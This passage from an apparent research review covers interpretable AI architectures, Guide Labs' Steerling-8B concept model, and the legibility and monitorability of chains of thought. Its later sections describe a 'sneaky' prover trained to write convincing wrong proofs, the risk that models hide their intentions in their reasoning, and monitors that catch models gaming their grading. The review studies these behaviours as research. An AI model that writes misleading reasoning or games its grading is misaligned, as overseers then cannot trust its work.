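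In another test, the model read sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to continue with the pronoun for the first person named. In every example used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On new sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the small, readable circuits that the search found were almost always wrong on those sentences, because they described a method that the model did not use.

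Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The experiments also set unwanted nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The evidence for the bracket circuit includes more than its size, because the circuit correctly predicted new errors in the full model. Few of the 20 tasks have had a test like that.

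Whether a circuit counts as smaller also depends on whether we count its weights or its nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a finished image classifier and compared the circuits for 100 kinds of object before and after. The circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights but slightly more nodes, so a reader would have no fewer parts to understand. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most comparisons, so training a model to be sparse seems to have a benefit that deleting weights afterwards does not.

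### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all kinds of training text.

Their program sets one weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing those tokens and writes up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the rule applies. If this undoes 90 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply undoes 5 percent, the rule scores 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75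 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

The table shows what share of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed on new text. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten samples of new text was reliably high.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
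| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives ranges of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the first column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but increases the ratio of sparse to dense. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text.

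Some of that gap may exist because a dense model spreads its work over so many weights that removing one barely changes anything, which leaves the program little to describe. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and they can refer only to nearby tokens. Even in the best case, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable description yet. The method can be quite precise where it works. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine incoming weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

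### Cheaper routes to sparse models

To reduce the compute required, OpenAI suggested either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a start on the second approach, though their method still requires training a sparse model. They trained one alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

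Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave existing models extra training that removes links in attention. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this training removed all but about 0.4 percent of the links without raising the pretraining loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method changes only attention, so the neurons are presumably as hard to interpret as before.

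Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights of a finished model. A layer's weights form a table W, and the method looks for two tables A and B, both with many zeros, such that

W ≈ A × B

Each step between A and B then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can trace it much as they would a neuron in a sparse model. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 main tables in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Training from scratch used 2.9 billion tokens of text, about 140 times the 20.6 million used for the rewriting.

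That saves a lot of training for anyone who already has a dense model, but the token count doesn't include training GPT-2 itself. The rewritten model is also less sparse, with about 68 percent of its weights set to zero, compared with 99.9 percent in the sparsest OpenAI models. In a newer model with 27 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues replaced only one table. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the extra compute and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as obstacles to weight-sparse training.

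### Transformers made only of multiplication and addition

Another group of researchers keeps all the weights and changes the operations between them. In a simple transformer, a layer of neurons computes

D(ReLU(Ex))

where x is the list of incoming numbers, E and D are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU works like a set of switches. Which ones are on depends on the text, so nobody can tell from the weights alone how two inputs will combine. A bilinear layer uses two tables, L and R, and multiplies their results entry by entry:

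D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

If one entry of Lx is 2a + b and the matching entry of Rx is a + 3b, their product is 2a² + 7ab + 3b². The coefficient 7 measures exactly how strongly a and b act together, and it is the same for every input text. If attention also uses only multiplication and addition, nearly the whole model becomes a tensor network, a very large formula of this kind that researchers can study with the standard tools of linear algebra.

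In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each. The tensor version needed about 4 percent more data than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss. Allowing for several uncertainties, Riggs estimates that the new kind of attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better in running time.

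That estimate depends on some generous assumptions. Ordinary attention ran much faster in the tests because its code is highly optimised, and Riggs assumed that tensor attention could be made equally fast per step. The tensor version had about 10 percent more parameters, and it did much worse in smaller models, possibly because the settings had been tuned for ordinary attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes such models as comparable to standard transformers on language tasks, but part of its evidence is Riggs's result.

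Even a 15 percent penalty would be tiny next to the 100-fold or 1,000-fold penalty for sparse weights. But Gao and colleagues could draw a working circuit and predict its errors, whereas Riggs cannot yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. The formula for one layer is easy to read, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a simple part to look for. Riggs also expects that training these models to be easier to interpret would reduce their capability further, by an amount nobody has measured.

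## Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts

Researchers who train a sparse model have to work out afterwards what its neurons mean. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, first compiled a list of 33,732 concepts, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine", and then trained a language model with about 8 billion weights to use them. It announced the model in February 2026 and released its weights (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design and report that it reduces capability only slightly. They work for Guide Labs, which sells the model through a platform called Clarity.

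### Rebuilding the model's state as a sum

Just before a transformer predicts a token, it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. An output layer converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two, which rewrites the hidden state h as

h = k + u + ε

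Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model formed during training without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Every concept has its own list of numbers, and its weight is a score between 0 and 1. In the finished model, each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

The output layer only multiplies and adds. If W_y holds its weights for token y, then

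score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

and the first two terms split further into one number per concept. Suppose the text is "The judge sentenced him to five years in", and take two possible next tokens. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Concept score | "prison" | "college" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing (named) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Higher education (named) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
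| Discovered concept, no name | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Residual | – | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 3.5 |

A lead of 2.5 makes "prison" about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely as "college". The contributions are exact, and if a user deletes the one from "criminal sentencing", the totals become 2.4 for "prison" and 2.6 for "college".

However, they explain only the last step. Thirty-two ordinary transformer layers produce the 0.9 score for "criminal sentencing", and those layers are as hard to read as any others. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

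Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently. Its training taught it to process blanks, which ordinary models never learn to do, so researchers can compare a word in the prompt with a blank and measure how much the word mattered. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, though Madsen and colleagues stress that this resemblance does not show that the passages caused the output.

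### Labelling the training text

Steerling-8B needed concept labels for about 11 billion passages, compared with 11,788 photographs for the bird concept bottlenecks, so Guide Labs automated the labeling. Mistral Small, an open language model, attached 10 to 15 short tags to each of 44 million passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. Mistral Small rated the clusters for coherence, Guide Labs discarded about 17,000, and Mistral Small named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text.

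The labels are rough. Mistral Small rated a sample of them from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present in the passage, and the average was 2.94. Human raters scored earlier batches about 0.4 higher than Mistral Small did.

Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words unusually common in passages with a given label, but not the label itself. They reported a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and noise in 17 percent. Eight annotators then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, while names taken from similar concepts scored below 3. The automatic names therefore seem to suit the words they summarise, at least in this small sample. The study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it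 doesn't show that the model uses a concept as its name suggests.

A label applies to a whole passage, not to particular tokens. During training, the program combines a concept's scores k₁, k₂, … at the passage's blanked-out tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training pushes this result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

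### Training models with and without the module

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, on the same text with the same training method. The models had between 9 million and 5.7 billion weights, not counting the module. For each of four compute budgets, they trained several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable. They then fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute, so a larger b means that loss falls faster as compute grows. In a second fit, they estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The brackets give 90 percent confidence intervals.

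| Models | b | Loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, opaque | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion, opaque | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

In both pairs, the fitted loss falls faster with concepts than without, and the intervals for b do not overlap, so the gap narrows as compute grows. These fits do not support "the same slope and a small constant gap", which is how Guide Labs describes the result in its summary of its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The paper itself describes a small, fixed shift in the exponents, which would make the gap change with compute.

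Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves of models with concepts to the concept module's share of the weights. The module contains the same number of concepts in every model, so it accounts for about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, so performance appears to improve faster than it would among large models. If the fitted trends continued, models with concepts would eventually overtake opaque ones, but the shrinking disadvantage is a reason to doubt that they will.

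The comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the paper. These runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations, a factor of about 50, and the runs with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² calculations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs, and Guide Labs did not train a matching opaque model.

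Extending the narrowing trend would be risky, because the finished model did worse than forecast. Its loss was 2.72, while the simple curve had predicted 2.25 and a curve that levels off had predicted 2.61. On average, the model gives the correct token about 10 percent less probability than even the better forecast implied.

The compute budgets include the concept module but not the labelling. By a rough estimate, running the labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens took about 2 percent as much compute as training Steerling-8B, so leaving it out changes little.

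### What a constant gap would cost

Guide Labs argues that a constant gap is "not a growing tax". Whether that is true depends on what stays constant. Suppose an opaque model's loss is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is loss that no amount of compute can remove. If the interpretable model's loss is always higher by a fixed amount δ, it needs more compute, C′, to match the opaque model:

C′/C = (1 − δ·C^α / A)^(−1/α)

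This multiple rises with C. Once the opaque model's removable loss, A·C^(−α), has fallen to δ, no amount of compute is enough. But if the gap is a fixed share s of the removable loss, then

C′/C = (1 + s)^(1/α)

which does not depend on C. The table uses invented values: α = 0.15, A = 1, δ = 0.05 and s = 5 percent.

| Opaque model's compute | Its removable loss | Compute multiple, gap fixed at 0.05 | Compute multiple, gap fixed at 5% |
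|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 0.13 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.045 | No amount is enough | 1.4 |

Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a constant gap in loss takes more and more compute to close. If Guide Labs' summary were literally correct, the extra compute needed for interpretability would grow with model size.

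On the paper's fitted curves, the loss with concepts falls relative to the opaque loss by about 2 percent for every tenfold increase in compute in left-to-right models, and by about 4 percent in diffusion models, which doesn't exactly match either version. This implies that the multiple of compute a concept model needs to match an opaque one falls as compute grows, a more favorable result for Guide Labs than its own summary gives. But the trend holds only for the budgets tested, and it may be due entirely to a disadvantage in the small models that fades with scale. Nobody has measured the multiple at the scale of Steerling-8B.

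Madsen and colleagues plot the gap but do not state its size, which matters because closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute. With b at 0.060, a model whose loss is 1 percent above the opaque model's would need about 18 percent more compute to match it, and one whose loss is 5 percent above would need about 2.3 times as much. Even 2.3 times is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that weight-sparse models need.

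### Comparison with other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Guide Labs' summary includes the compute each model used. The last column is a recalculation without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
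| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11 percent lower with less compute. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, probably because of its training data. After the main training run, it got 14.0 percent of those problems right, close to LLaMA2's 13.1. Guide Labs then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, about a tenth of them from a mathematics collection, and its score rose to 44.4.

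LLaDA is the closest match, since it is also a diffusion model and used about twice the compute, but it scored ten points higher. The table can't separate the effect of the concept module from the effects of data and training choices. At least one of those choices hurt Steerling-8B. During the main run, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to blanking out too much of the text late in training, which is unrelated to concepts. The paired runs are better evidence because the two runs in each pair used the same data and method.

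### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures in the paired experiment, and all four improved with compute in both kinds of model. Here are the values for Steerling-8B and for the version trained to follow instructions:

| Measure | Better if | Steerling-8B | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | Lower | 1.546 | 2.863 |
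| Share of the prediction from the concept module | Higher | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low detection error is weak evidence that the model recognises concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. Passages in the labelling model's held-out test had about eight labels each. A program that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have an error of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release post gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text, which shows that the model can recognise them.

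The overlap measure detects only linear relationships, and it got considerably worse when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. For the last measure, Mistral Small, the language model that named the concepts, also judges whether each name fits the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. Madsen and colleagues' claim that they did not directly train for this match is true of the main run but not of the later training stage, which explicitly rewarded the model for producing words typical of a concept when researchers added that concept to its state.

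### How much passes through named concepts

The 87.6 percent figure counts both named and discovered concepts. In the example about the judge, the concept module supplies (3.6 + 1.5) / 6.0 = 85 percent of the score for "prison", but named concepts supply 60 percent. Madsen and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the real model. They trained the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, so the combined share could be high even if the named ones contributed little. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 discovered concepts, but anyone who wants to name all 101,000 must interpret them after training, as with an opaque model.

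The measure also counts the size of each contribution without its sign. If named concepts add 5 to a token's score, discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept module's share is 10/11, even though its contributions cancel out and the net score of 1 comes entirely from the residual.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the module's role, given the residual, when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion weights without a residual, its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short text from four options fell from about 36 to 31 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and they kept the residual. The release post reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B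 had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because the finished model had a residual for most of its training.

The residual also means that the module, when used as designed, doesn't change the hidden state. Because ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which includes a diagram of Steerling-8B, lists the last steps as removing the concept information from the state and then adding it back. If someone replaced all the concept scores with random numbers, the explanation would be meaningless, but the residual would change to compensate and every prediction would stay the same.

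Training makes such an outcome less likely because it sometimes removes the residual, so k + u must carry most of the information by itself. But that information can be in u instead of k. Unlike in a strict concept bottleneck, the full hidden state still reaches the output layer, which may be one reason the module reduces performance so little.

### Whether the names describe the computation

In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety writers' name for training a model against the tool used to inspect it. Nobody replied to the comment, but the paper answers part of it. Deleting one concept's term while leaving the others alone changes the token scores by exactly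 the amount shown. This is not a complete answer because, as the random-numbers case shows, a meaningless concept would pass the same test.

Leakage is a risk here too. For example, Madsen and colleagues note that a concept named "sports" can also carry information about gender. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels during the main run. In a smaller model, the match between names and tokens stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when they phased out the replacement early, but reached about 3.7 when they kept replacing half of the scores. They do not report training a model on shuffled labels, which would show how much the names matter, as the test with random words did for the bird classifiers.

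Steering provides more direct evidence. If a concept's list of numbers represents that concept, adding the list to the hidden state should make the model write about the concept. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* shows a few examples in which changing concepts removed unwanted content. The later paper describes a larger test of 72 random concepts, in which Mistral Small scored the output from 0 to 2.

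| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the main training run, steering brought out a concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the text much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers added them. Madsen and colleagues explain that training had not included such additions. They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, which improved the scores for both concept strength and text quality. This makes the model easier to control, but the improved scores are weaker evidence of how it used its concepts before the extra training.

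*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments on common language models in which a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another case, two directions each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. These results are a further reason for caution about steering in Steerling-8B, because steering adds the concept in earlier layers and later layers can transform it in complicated ways. They don't affect the model's final sum, because its output layer is linear by design.

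Anyone can download Steerling-8B, but few outside studies have tested it. One of them, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), uses the model's controls to set concept scores to chosen values, and also reports experiments on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. But the study describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, when only about 8 percent are, so someone who has matched the concepts to the errors needs to check its conclusion about Steerling-8B.

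## Training language models to write readable reasoning

Steerling-8B's concept scores come from 32 layers that nobody can read. The layers of a reasoning model are just as opaque, but before answering a hard question, the model writes out intermediate steps in ordinary words, called a chain of thought. A person can follow these steps without knowing anything about neurons.

In the earlier cases, builders restricted a model to make it readable and then measured how much capability it lost. Written reasoning initially required no such sacrifice, since researchers adopted it because it makes models more accurate. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. A tradeoff arises when further training makes the text harder to read or less informative, and the developer has to give something up to prevent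 that.

### Legible and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can easily follow and check it, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a student asks a multiple-choice physics question and adds that she thinks the answer is B. The model writes six correct lines of algebra that end in B. The text is legible, and she can confirm from it that B is right. But the model may have chosen B because she suggested it, and might have written six plausible lines ending in C if she had suggested C. In that case the algebra is unfaithful. A chain of thought can also be faithful but illegible. For example, a page of abbreviations in two languages could record exactly the steps the model used, but she couldn't follow it.

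Whether reasoning needs to be easy to check or to show how the model reached its answer depends on what the reader wants to know. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, but a bank that wants to know whether a model refused an applicant because of her surname learns little from a clear argument about her debts. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, draw the same distinction and hold that in high-stakes settings a correct answer matters more than an understanding of how the model reached it. They therefore studied only legibility in their experiment at OpenAI.

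### A strong writer and a weak reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for readability. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People checking these solutions under time limits made nearly twice as many errors as they did when checking solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model.

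The alternative was to make the strong model, the prover, write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Ideally, the prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept them all and reject every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it. Without the requirement to reject wrong solutions, a verifier that accepted everything would look excellent as long as the prover made few mistakes.

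Training went in rounds, and each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced mix from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles, which the prompt assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing to the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

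Both models then restarted from their original weights, and the next verifier's training data included the new solutions. A trick that worked in one round usually failed in the next, so the prover had to find another.

If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions to the same problem, the reward was

- +V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer suits the role
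- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the prover, in the helpful role, writes four solutions with V′ of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The first is correct and earns 3. The second is wrong and loses 1. The other two lose 1 each whether or not they are correct, so the prover gains nothing from a correct answer that the verifier rates as unconvincing.

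In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36, an easy mistake to spot. By the third round, the sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplies 15 by five to get 75. All the arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

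A verifier could also succeed by recognising the style of each role instead of checking the mathematics. In the first round, a very small classifier could learn to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on style.

The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility, perhaps because the prover could then more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each size, so they cannot rule out the settings as the cause.

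### Testing the solutions on people

Seventy-five paid judges assessed solutions from different stages of training. They had 45 seconds for each solution, saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones, and never learned whether they had judged correctly. Across about 16,000 judgements, they were faster and more accurate on helpful solutions from later rounds than on those from earlier ones. By the end of training, the helpful solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had already had some training on mathematics written by people.

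Training the prover for legibility as well as correctness raised its accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 percent with legibility training and 80 percent without it, which would mean the model started near 40 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

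A loss of twenty percentage points is far larger than that of most interpretable models for tables and images, but there are reasons to think the figure is too high. The experiment required the model to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it. The comparison model also came from late in its training, and an earlier version would have been less accurate but more legible. Judges had 45 seconds to check each solution, and one they could not check in that time may be clear in five minutes. All the problems came from one collection of school mathematics with known answers, so the loss on other tasks could be larger or smaller.

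The evidence on deception is weaker. In a pilot study, judges were less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, as one would expect if people and the verifier missed the same flaws. But only ten judges took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend.

The game also does not reward faithful reasoning. The reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, so a prover that worked out the answer internally and then wrote a proof for the verifier would do as well as one that used the steps it wrote. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the chain of thought may make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

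### Writing the proof separately

They suggested letting one model reason however it likes and having a second model turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution for a weak verifier while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing proofs of wrong answers, as in the original game. These are the results on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

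| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model that both solves and convinces | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, whereas the single model lost about 35 points. Kim and Lee say the single model may have lost some of that accuracy because it had no room to reason before it began its proof. The translator requires more compute, though, because a developer has to run a second model for every answer.

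Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on people, and observed only that they became shorter and more structured. Their models were also much weaker than those of Kirchner and colleagues, so their results do not show that translation would remove the whole legibility tax in a stronger model.

They call their translator "faithful" because its answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time, which is a narrower sense of the word than this report uses. The translator writes its proof after the solver has fixed the answer, so the proof is a post hoc explanation. Unlike with the bank's imitation scorecard, however, a reader can check whether the argument is valid without knowing anything about the solver. The arrangement also puts no pressure on the solver to make its own notes look convincing, so someone investigating its behaviour could still read them.

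### A reward for keeping to one language

Reasoning also became less legible in a far more capable model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, possibly because the underlying model was trained mostly on text in those two languages.

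For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

(words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language to its reward for accuracy. If the target was English and 900 of 1,000 words were English, the language reward was 0.9. Of two correct solutions, the one with the larger share of words in the target language therefore earned more.

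To isolate the new reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on mathematics comparable and made performance on coding slightly worse. DeepSeek plots these results as curves and doesn't give a figure for the drop in coding performance.

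The full-sized models' scores at successive stages are less informative about the effect of this reward, because several things changed between stages. R1-Zero skipped the stage in the second column, which trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The next stage added the language reward.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
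|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek attributes the drop in mathematics scores after training on the readable examples to the small number of examples. Further training recovered most of the loss, and the final model did better than R1-Zero on AIME and coding but worse on the olympiad and the science questions. The two lower scores may not be due to readability, because R1 also had to learn to write essays and follow instructions, and DeepSeek did not train a version that learned those things while reasoning illegibly.

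DeepSeek justified the loss by saying that people prefer readable reasoning, rather than by citing safety. (A later section examines whether users like seeing a model's reasoning.) The reward improves legibility only in a very limited way because it just counts words. A chain of thought entirely in English could still leave out whatever decided the answer.

### Paying for informative reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if someone who reads it can predict things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. This property falls between legibility and faithfulness, and is easier to measure. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that text can give a monitor useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that the tests for a program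 are weak and that it could pass them by printing the expected outputs, the monitor has good reason to inspect the program, whether or not the text describes how the model actually produced it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of monitorability. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can find signs in the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps a solution took or whether the model gamed its grading. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains of thought tended to be more informative.

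Training for correct answers did not appear to make reasoning much less informative in two of OpenAI's largest training runs. Such training ruined legibility in the earlier experiment, but both results can hold, because a person with 45 seconds may give up on a rambling text even if another model can still find the relevant sentence in it.

To measure the tradeoff between capability and ease of monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, let each reason for different lengths of time, and compared them at equal scores on mathematics, science and coding. A larger model performs more calculation per token, so more of its work can happen inside the network instead of in the text. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

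The longer reasoning takes extra compute for every answer. As a rough rule, generating text takes about 2 calculations per weight per token. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion weights needs 30,000. Then the costs are

2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations for the large model

2 × 20 billion × 30,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations for the small one

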